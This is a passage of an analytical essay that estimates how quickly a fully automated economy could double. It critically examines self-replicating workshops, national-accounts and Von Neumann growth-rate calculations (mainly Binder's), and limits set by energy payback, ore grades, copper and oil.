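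Carl Feynman uses this argument to estimate a doubling time of five weeks for an automated workshop. It would weigh about 50 kg, occupy a cubic metre, and contain a small robot with a miniature lathe, mill and oven. He starts from an estimate that a machinist would need a year to build a full-sized machine shop. Tools at one fifth scale divide that time by 5, working around the clock divides it by 4, and the robot's clumsiness doubles it:

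52 weeks × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 5.2 weeks.

Each of these factors is a rough judgement. Feynman derived the one-year figure from the weight and price of machine tools and checked it with one machinist. The workshop would take six months to copy itself if the true figure were five years, or if the workshop were full size and his other assumptions were unchanged.

The five weeks don't include the time needed to make steel, electricity or electronics. Scaling from the American economy, Feynman estimates that 92% of the workshop's material by weight would be steel and 6% lubricant and cutting fluid. The remaining 2% includes the electronics, copper wire and grinding wheels. A "starter pack" of about a kilogram would supply the non-steel parts of each copy. One reader objected that most of the effort in making a workshop goes into those parts, because steel is easier to work. Feynman agreed that the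 parts are far more valuable per kilogram.

Under his plan, one workshop would become a billion in three years. Suppliers would have to deliver half a billion starter packs in the last five weeks, so the number of workshops could grow no faster than the electronics industry that supplied them.

Steelmaking doesn't scale down well either. A small batch of molten metal loses heat too quickly, and Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible batch is a cubic metre. A mill that produced five such batches a day could supply 15,000 workshops. Small workshops could make the mill's parts, but the mill would be large and take extra time to build. Feynman also notes that electric motors have to be larger in proportion to the rest of the machine when the machine is small.

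Another reader questioned whether a small, simple workshop makes sense on Earth. Simplicity helps on the Moon, where shipping is expensive, but a workshop in an industrial city can buy better tools and parts from its neighbours. Even ordinary workshops have proved difficult to automate. A reader of the *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* post described a company that had tried for more than a decade to fully automate its production. Its machining cells could often run unattended for more than six hours, but they still needed people.

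### Biological doubling times and nanotechnology

Freitas and Merkle compared replication time with mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems. On their trend line, a replicator 10,000 times lighter copies itself ten times as fast. The line gives about an hour for a bacterium, seven months for a one-kilogram replicator and ten years for a 100-tonne one. NASA's factory would be ten times faster than the line predicts, and Feynman's workshop about 15 times faster.

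From this chart, Freitas and Merkle suggest that machines a metre or more across would take months or years to copy themselves. But the chart is weak evidence for machines, because several of the artificial systems on it are only proposals and NASA's one-year figure is an assumption. Freitas and Merkle also acknowledge that replication time depends on more than mass. A Lego robot copies itself unusually quickly because it starts with ready-made parts, while a machine that has to make its parts from raw material takes longer.

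Freitas and Merkle estimate that replicators built with nanotechnology could copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, which would take less than six hours at that speed, although they give 2.5 days. Neither figure is evidence of how fast a real machine would copy itself.

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar use organisms to estimate how fast a robot population could eventually double. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days. Rats, which are stronger and more capable, can double in about six weeks. They conclude from these examples that days or weeks is a reasonable limit on the doubling time for robots.

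But rats and flies eat food made by other organisms, which contains proteins, fats and vitamins that they could not make from soil and air. In engineering terms, their closure is low. Algae partly answer this objection, since they grow from light, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, and some double within hours. They show that fast replication from simple materials is possible, but they don't produce the steel or power grids that an industrial economy would need in order to double.

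Davidson and Hadshar suggest that small replicators could multiply first and then, following built-in instincts or instructions from AI systems, switch to building larger and more complex machines. The time needed to build those machines would also limit how fast the economy could grow, and the doubling times of bacteria, flies and rats are not estimates of that building time.

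## Estimates from national accounts of how fast an automated economy could grow

National accounts are a more direct guide to how fast industry could double, because they record the equipment firms own and what they produce with it each year. Davidson and Hadshar use these accounts in their Forethought note to estimate how quickly American manufacturing could reproduce its own capital.

Manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using physical capital worth $5.4 trillion, which gives a doubling time of about two years. (The note has "billions", which must be an error for "trillions", but the ratio is the same.) Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for two factors that would lengthen this time and two that would shorten it. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and although human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, robots would cost something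 too. But automated factories could run day and night, and AI might get two to four times as much out of the same machines. They conclude that the doubling time would be a year or less.

Most of the change in the estimate comes from the last adjustment, because they expect the others roughly to cancel out. Without it, the estimate stays near two years. They also leave out wear, which uses up part of each year's production, and compounding, since new machines can help build the next ones before the stock has doubled. With continuous reinvestment, 2.6/5.4 gives a growth rate of 48% a year and a doubling time of 1.4 years. If 8% of the capital wears out each year, the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

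A more serious problem is that manufacturers buy ore, electricity and transport from industries whose equipment isn't included in the $5.4 trillion. Those industries would have to double too, and power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar they earn.

### How soon a humanoid repays its cost

For their second estimate, Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoids that can do any manual job. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good direction, produce twice as much per hour, so it would earn about $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would repay that in five months.

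They then lengthen this to between one and two years, mainly because of the cost of factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, which the owner might recover over ten years. If the robot stock has to double in one year, new factories have to pay for themselves in that year, so this part of the price rises tenfold. Suppose c is the part of the $100,000 that pays for factories, in thousands of dollars, and T is the doubling time in years. Earnings match costs when

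240T = 100 − c + 10c/T.

T is 1.1 years if factories account for a fifth of the price, 1.6 years if they account for half, and 2.0 years if they account for all of it. The note's range is therefore reasonable, although the note doesn't give the share.

The final adjustment halves the doubling time again, assuming that half of a robot's cost is human office work that AI would do almost for free. That share is a guess. Halving costs also doesn't halve the doubling time, because faster growth makes factories more expensive. In the equation above, halving every cost shortens the doubling time by only about 30%, to between 9 and 17 months. This still supports a doubling time of about a year, but not much less.

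A robot earns $240,000 only while labour is as scarce as it is now. Once robots are common, competition between their owners will lower the price of manual work, and each robot will take longer to repay its cost. The calculation therefore describes the profit on the first robots better than the growth of a whole economy, and Davidson and Hadshar give it less weight than their first calculation. They are also less certain of the result than "about a year" suggests, since they end their appendix by putting the initial doubling time at "a few years, rather than months or decades".

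### The Von Neumann growth rate

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses input-output tables to include the whole supply chain. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, sets out the calculation in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Davidson and Hadshar credit him and Constantin Arnscheidt with the idea behind their first estimate, so the similar results are not independent confirmation.

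The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces, now called the Von Neumann growth rate.

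The calculation needs three tables. The first, A, gives the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the steel and electricity that go into a car. The second, B, gives the capital it needs per unit of yearly output, such as the presses and buildings of a car plant. The third, D, gives the part of that capital that it must replace each year. If x is the list of every industry's output and g is the growth rate, then

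(I − A − D)x = gBx.

I is the identity matrix, which stands for output itself. The left side is what remains of each good after industries have used some of it up and replaced what wore out. The right side is the new capital that every industry needs to grow at rate g. With most combinations of industries, some goods would run short while others piled up. Only one combination keeps all goods in balance with every output positive, and its growth rate is the fastest the economy can sustain.

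An economy with two goods, machines and energy, shows how this works. Making a machine takes 0.2 units of energy, and making a unit of energy uses up 0.1 machines as parts. Producing one machine per year requires one machine in place, and producing one unit of energy per year requires two. Nothing else wears out.

If this economy makes 1,000 machines a year, it needs 200 units of energy, and producing that energy uses up 20 of the machines. The other 980 add to a stock of 1,400, of which 1,000 make machines and 400 produce energy. The growth rate is 980/1,400, or 0.70 a year, and the economy doubles in about a year. If a tenth of the stock also wore out each year, growth would fall to 0.60. Growth also depends heavily on the amount of capital per unit of output. If every industry needed twice as many machines for the same output, growth without wear would halve to 0.35.

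### Binder's results

Binder makes the same calculation for 398 American industries, using the 2017 tables. His capital figures include about $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings and $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants. The table shows the yearly growth rate as he adds one cost after another.

| Costs included so far | Today's plant hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
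|---|---|---|---|
| None for labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice as much capital for mining, oil and gas | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

"Emergency hours" means running plants around the clock, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. Binder expects robot factories to fall between the last two columns. If all output is reinvested, that gives a growth rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, or a doubling time of 9 to 14 months. If some is consumed, the doubling time is about 14 to 26 months. At today's plant hours, with every cost and consumption included, the economy takes three years to double.

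The last column also assumes that machines wear out at the same rate however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 9 percentage points lower in that column and 2.5 points lower at emergency hours.

Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and, by working nearly nonstop, replaces about four people. A data centre controls the robot, and $425,000 of equipment and buildings there can provide the computing for about 130 workers. The figure of 130 relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. The plausible range for that estimate covers four orders of magnitude.

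In Binder's earlier figures, making both robots and chips ten times as expensive cuts growth at emergency hours from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and raises the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. The economy still grows very fast, but the slowdown contradicts his claim in the August essay that even a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth much. Posting on a forum as djbinder, he concedes that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth greatly, though he expects them to fall quickly.

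At central cost estimates, robot production limits growth surprisingly little. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock repays its cost in six weeks, but the economy takes about a year to double because building the power stations, steelworks and machine shops for millions of robots takes longer. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output, while construction is 19.5% and machinery 17.1%.

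Binder also calculated the rate for other countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using less detailed tables and assuming that labour is free. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose capital or output figures are unreliable, the results range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. Their mean is 0.54, the same as the American figure calculated this way, so the result is not peculiar to American data. But these countries use similar technology and accounting rules, so any error in the method would probably affect them all.

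### Construction delays

A machine that has left the factory doesn't produce anything until someone has delivered and installed it, and a half-finished building is no use to its owner. Suppose each working machine produces a new machines a year, and each of those takes L years to come into use. The machines that start work today left production L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL). The growth rate is therefore

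g = a·exp(−gL).

With a = 1 and no delay, the economy grows at a rate of 1 a year. A half-year delay reduces this to 0.70, and a two-year delay to 0.43. The table gives the doubling times in months.

| New machines per machine per year | No delay | Half a year | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.5 |

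Construction delays matter more when machines are more productive. A tenfold rise in productivity makes the economy double ten times as fast if there is no delay, but only 2.6 times as fast if there is a two-year delay. This weakens forecasts in which cheaper robots keep shortening the doubling time, unless construction also becomes faster.

Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders add materials gradually, the average brick or beam sits idle for about half the construction period, so a six-month delay corresponds to a building that takes a year to finish. Most factories take one to two years. If the delay for buildings is a year, growth at emergency hours falls from 0.66 to 0.59 a year, before counting the extra mining costs. A two-year delay lowers it to 0.48, a doubling time of 17 months. On these figures, slow construction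 would noticeably slow an industrial explosion but would not prevent one.

### How much of the output owners reinvest

Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. The Von Neumann rate assumes that nobody consumes anything. In the two-good economy, when a tenth of the machines wear out each year, investing the whole surplus gives growth of 60% a year. Investing half gives 25%, which doubles the economy in 2.8 years, and investing a fifth gives only 4%, which doubles it in 17 years.

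The last figure is close to the 3% that the growth formula gave with Jones and Tonetti's values, which include an investment rate of a fifth. With full reinvestment, their other values would give growth of 35% a year, or a doubling time of two years. Much of the gap between an ordinary growth model and Binder's estimate therefore comes from the share of output that owners invest. The rest comes mainly from running plants for longer and from leaving out capital, such as housing, that doesn't help make more capital.

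An automated economy would probably reinvest more than a fifth of its output. Saving is much more attractive when capital can double in a year than when it earns 5%, and extra factories would not lack workers, as they would today. Binder accounts for consumption with a standard model in which people weigh having more now against having more later. The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The average answer in a survey of more than 200 economists implies that people would reinvest about three quarters of output if they cared about the future almost as much as the present. Binder's illustration is more cautious, cutting growth by 40% to 46%.

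His August essay uses a simpler case, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. Consumption would double at the same rate, so people could get richer while industry grew. Full reinvestment would cut the doubling time to ten months, if the reinvested half is counted after replacing what has worn out.

Binder also argues that competition would keep reinvestment high. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first is more than twice as large after two years. This is a good reason to expect military rivals to invest heavily, but a weaker one for ordinary firms, which invest only when they expect to sell what the new factories make.

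### Getting there from today's economy

All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. To reach that mix, the United States would have to increase construction from about 5% of output to nearly 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%.

Binder modelled this transition with simplified tables of 71 industries. In the model, a planner sets each industry's production and investment to reach the fastest-growing mix, while keeping consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because they are small now and other industries can easily supply what they need. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities to measure the size of the whole economy because everything needs energy.

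If plants run at emergency hours, there are no delays and consumption does not grow, utilities take 2.4 years to double. The next table adds a limit on the share of output that people invest and a delay that applies to all new capital.

| Largest share invested | Delay | First doubling of utilities | Further time to second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
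| 50% | one year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | none | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | one year | 6.7 years | more than 3.3 years |

Binder estimates that the first doubling would take four to five years under the most plausible combinations of assumptions. The second doubling comes sooner because by then the economy has most of the machinery and construction capacity it needs. Investing more than about 70% of output makes no difference at first, since the industries that make capital goods can't absorb any more.

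The robot stock starts near zero, passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. If each robot replaces four people, 20 million robots could do the work of 80 million people. But these figures come from the version without delays, in which consumption stays at today's level. As the economy grows, the share of output saved passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for so long, so his robot numbers are closer to a maximum than to a forecast, even if full automation has already arrived.

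The model also starts at the point when machines can do every job and investors have begun to act. In reality, the first robot factories would take time to plan and build, but industry may already have shifted towards automation by then, which would shorten the transition.

A simpler version suggests that a slow start would not delay the explosion for very long. In Binder's calculation, if investors put 13% of GDP each year into a separate automated sector that reinvests all its own output, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. With 130 times less investment, the automated sector has to double seven more times, but each doubling takes less than a year or so. The calculation assumes that even a small automated sector can buy every part it can't make, so the problem of vitamin parts applies here too.

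Converting existing buildings and machines to new uses would save a few months at most, because much of today's capital is housing and people need most of the rest to maintain their present standard of living.

### Methods that need less capital

Binder considers his one-year estimate conservative, because it keeps the production methods of 2017. Firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and capital grew slowly. With cheap robot labour, they could switch to methods that use more labour and less equipment. Allowing for this, he puts the growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling in four to eight months.

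He starts from a version with more detailed delays, in which the economy grows at 0.68 a year at emergency hours. This version already assumes that AI cuts construction times to the fastest on record and that permits take no time. Removing offices, payroll services and other things that only human workers need raises growth to 0.88 a year. He is most confident about this change, and it seems the easiest to defend, because a factory without workers doesn't need facilities for them.

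The other three changes are much less certain. Better management could bring average plants closer to the best ones, but Binder allows only about a 10% gain in productivity for this, counting only the adoption of methods that good firms already use. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that productivity could double or quadruple, but their figure includes direction by superhuman AI, and there is little evidence for a gain that large.

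Firms could also build cheaper capital that wears out sooner. When the economy doubles every year, a building designed to last 30 years is a tiny part of the total stock for nearly all its life, so making it that durable is wasteful. Finally, firms could use several robots for a job that one expensive machine does now. Together, the four changes raise the growth rate to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year, a doubling time of about six months.

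The estimates of how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become came from Claude, an AI model, and Binder says they are not based on measurements. For the last change, he relies on studies of how firms respond to small changes in wages, but applies them to a 92% fall in the cost of labour, far outside the range those studies covered.

Old production methods provide a partial check. With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017, because firms have since replaced workers with equipment. Binder selected 97 goods similar enough to compare across the decades and used his model to find the cheapest method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. He always took robots and computing from 2017.

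The modelled economy grows at a rate of 1.12 a year, doubling every 7.4 months, if the model exchanges only goods comparable by weight or energy content, such as aluminium and electricity, and leaves out what human workers need. With all 97 goods, better management and cheaper capital, the rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84, which means doubling every four and a half to five months. The historical evidence is stronger than the theoretical estimates because factories used these methods. But a product from 1947 may not meet a modern factory's standards even if it weighs the same, and the higher growth rates depend on comparing old and new machinery by price.

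These rates also leave out consumption and the rising cost of mining. An economy that doubled in six months with full reinvestment would take a year to double if people consumed half of the output left after replacing worn-out capital.

### Weaknesses of the method

No economy has ever had free labour, so nobody can compare the Von Neumann rate with observed growth. Leontief's success with steel shows that input-output tables can predict which materials a growing economy needs, but it doesn't show how fast an economy could grow if half of it were construction, machinery and metals. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, similarly warns that predictions of explosive growth extend growth models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

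Because the calculation holds production methods fixed, it leaves out improvements that could make growth faster. It also treats each industry as able to expand as far as necessary at its present average cost, which could overstate growth. Machinery's share of output has to rise 16-fold in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and new machine shops may be harder to build or supply than the existing ones.

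Measuring goods in dollars causes little trouble by itself. Suppose the price of energy doubled in the two-good example. Each machine would need twice as many dollars' worth of energy, but each dollar's worth of energy would need half as much capital, so the growth rate would still be 0.70. The larger problem is that each industry sells many products, and treating them as one good means assuming that a dollar's worth of simple pumps requires the same inputs as a dollar's worth of precision machine tools.

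The capital data are weaker because American accounts give equipment and buildings for only about 70 groups of industries, so each of the 398 industries gets its group's average. A chip plant may need much more capital per dollar of output than other electronics factories, and the average would hide this. When a forum reader raised chips as a possible bottleneck, djbinder replied that they are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. He added that he had not examined them in detail and might have missed a problem inside a larger group.

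The accounts also value capital after subtracting its loss of value with age. A ten-year-old truck may be worth a quarter of its original price and still carry a full load, but carrying a second load at the same time requires a whole new truck. If equipment loses value faster than it loses capacity, the data understate how much new capital the economy needs to grow. In the extreme case where it needs twice as much, growth before subtracting wear would be half as fast. The figures also include only equipment and structures, so they leave out the materials and unfinished goods that factories would need to stock in larger amounts as they grew.

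The calculation treats each country as a closed economy that makes everything by its own methods. This is reasonable for the world as a whole, which has no external trade, but not for a single country that imports many of its machines. The United States might have to learn to make goods it now imports, or wait for its suppliers to expand. This matters less for a group of countries that automate together.

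Another reason for caution is that the transition model assumes a planner who knows every industry's needs years ahead and never builds the wrong factory. Real investors have to guess how many machine tools the economy will need in three years, and a shortage of one part can leave an expensive plant idle. AI might make planning much better than it is now, but the model assumes perfect planning from the first day, so its timetable is the shortest possible under its other assumptions.

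All the estimates assume full automation, and Binder also assumes that companies have already completed the research needed to build capable robots and AI workers. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and a forum user who reposted the episode commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This criticism is fair and applies equally to Davidson and Hadshar.

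Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. This is true of Jones and Tonetti, in whose model growth stays slow for decades because people keep doing some essential tasks. But Binder leaves out the choice of how much to invest. In his own transition model, utilities take almost six years to double if people consume 80% of output, even with full automation, emergency hours and no delays. That is far faster than today's growth but much slower than doubling every year.

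## Limits set by energy, minerals and heat

Binder's growth rates assume that industry can keep buying energy and ore for not much more than they cost today. A shortage could slow growth, because each tonne of metal or unit of electricity would take more machinery to produce, or it could stop growth once the economy reached a certain size. Such a limit is weak evidence of how fast the economy would grow before reaching it. If growth had to stop after eight doublings, each could still take one year or twenty.

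### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to deliver the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. If all the panels' output goes into making more panels, their number can grow continuously at 10% a day, which doubles it in 6.9 days. An economy that runs on these panels can't keep doubling faster than that, however many robots it has.

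In practice, most energy goes to uses other than building power systems. If a tenth goes into building them, the energy supply can grow by 10% a year with a payback time of one year, or double every 69 days with a payback time of ten days.

Binder calculated payback times from the American input-output tables, assuming that machines do all the work, plants run at emergency hours and nobody builds facilities for human workers. With today's mix of energy sources, the payback time is about 41 days for oil and gas extraction and 30 days for electricity generation. If electricity from ordinary solar farms replaces fossil fuels, the payback time for electricity rises to 1.6 years. The maximum growth rate of the whole economy falls from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, and the doubling time rises from 7 months to 17.

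Even with fossil fuels, energy production limits growth more than any other sector does. But if energy were free, maximum growth would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because the economy would still have to build steelworks and machine shops. In the solar economy, the payback time of electricity generation alone caps growth at 0.64 a year, close to the 0.48 for the whole economy.

Solar power is more expensive when it has to supply electricity at night, because it then needs storage. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares several ways of supplying all electricity, using equipment costs projected for 2030. The economy could grow at 0.79 a year on fossil fuels, 0.68 on solar power without storage, 0.65 on wind, 0.50 on nuclear power and 0.45 on solar power with four hours of batteries. A forum reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder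 agreed. If each further hour of storage added as much to the economy's doubling time as each of the first four did, twelve hours would raise it to 2.6 years, a growth rate of about 0.27 a year. This is probably too pessimistic for a real grid, because a mixture of sources would need less storage. In his August essay, Binder expects that, at today's production costs, an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

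### Solar panels that last a year

Most of the material in a solar panel is there so that it can last 25 years outdoors. When the stock of panels doubles every few months, each panel needs to last only one year. Binder therefore designed a system that takes as little energy as possible to build.

His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines unroll over the ground and pin down with steel staples. It contains two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well. At a sunny site, sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film converts a quarter of this to electricity, but dust, heat and wiring reduce the output by a fifth, to 40 watts. A square metre of film therefore produces 3.5 MJ a day. Making it takes 4.1 MJ, which it generates in 1.2 days.

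Recovering the energy used to build the rest of the system takes longer. The table shows the energy needed for each average watt delivered to users 1,000 km away.

| Component | Energy to build | Time to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Storage | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

The payback time is 4.3 days without the long transmission line and 28 days with a 3,000 km line. Storage consists of iron-air batteries, which release energy as iron rusts and store it by turning the rust back into iron. They lose almost half of the energy put into them, but the iron ore costs almost nothing.

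Nearly all the improvement over today's panels comes from using less material. Chemistry sets a minimum energy for making each material, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Binder calculates that if every material were made with the minimum energy, the payback time would fall from ten days to about three.

A ten-day energy payback would allow the system to double in a week if building its factories took no energy. But fast growth leaves little time to recover what went into building them, as with the factories that make humanoids. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, has to run for 16 days before making its metal has used as much energy as building the cell did. If the number of cells doubles every 13 days, their average age is only 19 days, so building them takes almost as much energy as making the metal.

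The payback time T, in days, therefore rises with the growth rate g. For the system in the table,

T = 10.4 + 154g and g = 1/T.

The solution is growth of 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Binder's four designs, with and without storage and long transmission lines, have doubling times of 9 to 23 days. Even if every step in the supply chain involves up to twelve days of waiting or transport, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

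These results depend on equipment that nobody makes at scale. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached an efficiency of 28%, but the film would have to keep working outdoors for a year. Researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of the nearly 9,000 hours in a year. Binder developed the design with help from Claude, the AI model he also used for his estimates of cheaper capital. Claude then estimated the size and construction time of the lightest possible plant for each of 36 processes, and most of the construction times were two to three weeks. Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously.

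The estimates for solar panels affect the doubling time much more than the estimates for factories do. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which Binder treats as the best current practice. If every plant took that long, his equation would still give a doubling time of about a month. With the amount of equipment today's factories use, he gets 32 days. But today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, so if the film failed and nothing replaced it, energy alone would keep the doubling time above eight months.

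These figures show that energy need not prevent doubling within weeks, but they are not forecasts for the whole economy. Robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains, which Binder thinks could be a tighter limit.

### How much harder mining would become

*The AI Industrial Explosion* also estimates how much more equipment miners would need per tonne if the economy were two, five or ten times its present size.

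| Resource | Years of supply at today's rate | Equipment per tonne, economy 2× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 76 | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Aluminium | 64 | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Copper | 43 | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× |
| Nickel | 35 | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| Lithium | 125 | 1.0× | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| Oil | 41 | about 2× | not enough oil | not enough oil |

The years of supply for the metals are based on reserves, the part of known deposits that companies could mine profitably now. The oil figure includes all the oil that companies could still recover.

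Miners use the best ore first, so the ore grade (the share of metal in the rock) falls over time. Halving the grade doubles the amount of rock miners must dig and crush for each tonne of metal. Copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Binder expects the poorest ore in use to contain 0.25% when the economy is five times as large, half of today's grade, which would double the equipment needed. Smelting costs stay the same because miners first concentrate the ore to a standard grade.

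Iron is much less of a problem because even the poorest iron ores are about half as rich as the best. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, and the main difficulty is the electricity needed to smelt it. Good nickel ore is unusually scarce, with only 1.7% of the metal in the richest tenth of the grade range. One region of the Pacific seabed holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the reserves on land, but nobody had mined it commercially by 2025.

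Poorer ore would hardly slow growth. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc all needed ten times as much equipment, the maximum growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Mining is about 1% of American output, according to Binder, so even large increases in its cost have little effect on the total. But this calculation assumes there is still ore to mine.

### Skinner's barrier and the supply of copper

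In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that the cost of scarce metals would jump, rather than rise smoothly, as ore got poorer. Some of the copper in the Earth's crust forms its own mineral grains, which miners can separate from crushed rock. Most of the rest consists of single atoms trapped inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them requires breaking down the rock chemically. Switching from the first source to the second, known as crossing the mineralogical barrier, would multiply the energy needed by an estimated 100 to 1,000. The same barrier applies to nickel, zinc, tin, lead, gold and silver, but not to iron or aluminium.

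For copper, the barrier is probably at a grade of about 0.1%. Binder's tenfold economy would mine ore containing 0.15% copper, which is below the 0.2% he gives as the practical minimum for ordinary methods. His estimates stop at a twentyfold rise in mining equipment. Extending them to a hundredfold rise for copper, nickel, lead and zinc gives growth of about 0.63 a year. A thousandfold rise gives about 0.22 a year, at which rate the economy would take three years to double, or longer if the extra energy were included.

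The world might reach the barrier sooner than Binder's table implies. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) gives US Geological Survey figures for 2015, when known deposits held 1.5 billion tonnes of unmined copper and undiscovered deposits probably held another 3.5 billion. People had already mined 600 million tonnes by then. That total has since risen to about 800 million, nearly all of which is still in use. If the amount of copper in use grows in step with the economy, the mined and unmined copper together is enough for an economy about seven times as large as today's. A tenfold economy would need copper from beyond the barrier or from deposits that geologists don't expect to exist. Binder's figure of 2.1 billion tonnes in known deposits overstates the remaining supply because it includes the copper already mined.

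However, past estimates of copper resources have been much too low. USGS (2026) describes reserves as a "working inventory", since companies look for new deposits only as they need them. Copper reserves were 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since produced 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million. The estimate for all deposits, discovered or not, was 1.6 billion tonnes in 1970 and is now about three times as high.

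New copper discoveries would not help for long if production doubled every year. Today's reserves would last 43 years at constant production but only five with annual doubling, and reserves five times as large would last just over seven.

Substitutes for copper would help more. Flanagan lists aluminium as a replacement in power cables, electrical equipment and radiators, and plastic as a replacement in pipes. An aluminium wire needs about 60% more cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are about 30% larger, which matters more in a robot's arm than in a factory. Aluminium is so plentiful that a copper shortage would probably change how people build things without limiting how large the economy can get.

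Gold and silver are harder to replace in some uses. One reader of Binder's series calculated that matching current mine output of both metals by extracting them from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy. He added that people would use less as the price rose. Most of the world's gold is in jewellery and bars, which electronics firms could buy and melt down, so gold would run short much later than the calculation suggests. The objection is stronger for silver because industry uses a larger share of it.

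Lithium shows how a demand forecast can exaggerate a shortage. By one informal estimate, making a billion robots a year would take ten times today's lithium production. That is 2.4 kg per robot, enough for a battery of more than 20 kilowatt-hours, which is about a third the size of an electric car's and much larger than a humanoid would normally carry. World lithium output also rose by 31% in the latest year, while consumption rose by 20% (USGS, 2026). At 31% a year, output would grow tenfold in about eight and a half years.

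The time needed to open mines could slow growth long before deposits run out. The International Energy Agency found in *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2021) that mines took more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Robots and AI might make exploration and construction much faster, and governments could issue permits more quickly. But even if a mine took only three years to open, an economy that doubled every year would need seven times its existing mining capacity under construction at all times. Investors would have to start those mines when demand for the metal was an eighth of what it would be when the mines opened.

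### Oil

Oil differs from copper because people burn most of it. Companies have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly another 1,500 billion. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that about 500 billion barrels, a third of past production, went into making the buildings, machines and roads that exist today. An economy four times as large would need three times as many again, and building them would use up the remaining 1,500 billion barrels.

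This leaves out the oil that vehicles and factories would burn in the meantime. Counting that oil as well, Binder estimates that each additional set would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, which would exhaust the oil when the economy was 2.5 to 3 times its present size. Either way, oil would run out within two doublings if people kept using it as they do now.

Running short of oil would force a change of fuel but would not stop growth. Using the International Energy Agency's 2012 figures for remaining natural gas, Binder finds enough for an economy eight to ten times as large. Coal would last much longer, and companies already make liquid fuel from it commercially. Climate limits the use of both fuels more tightly than the amount left in the ground does. Running short of oil would therefore matter mainly because an economy that runs on electricity would grow more slowly, unless something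 like Binder's plastic film works.

### Land, sunlight and waste heat

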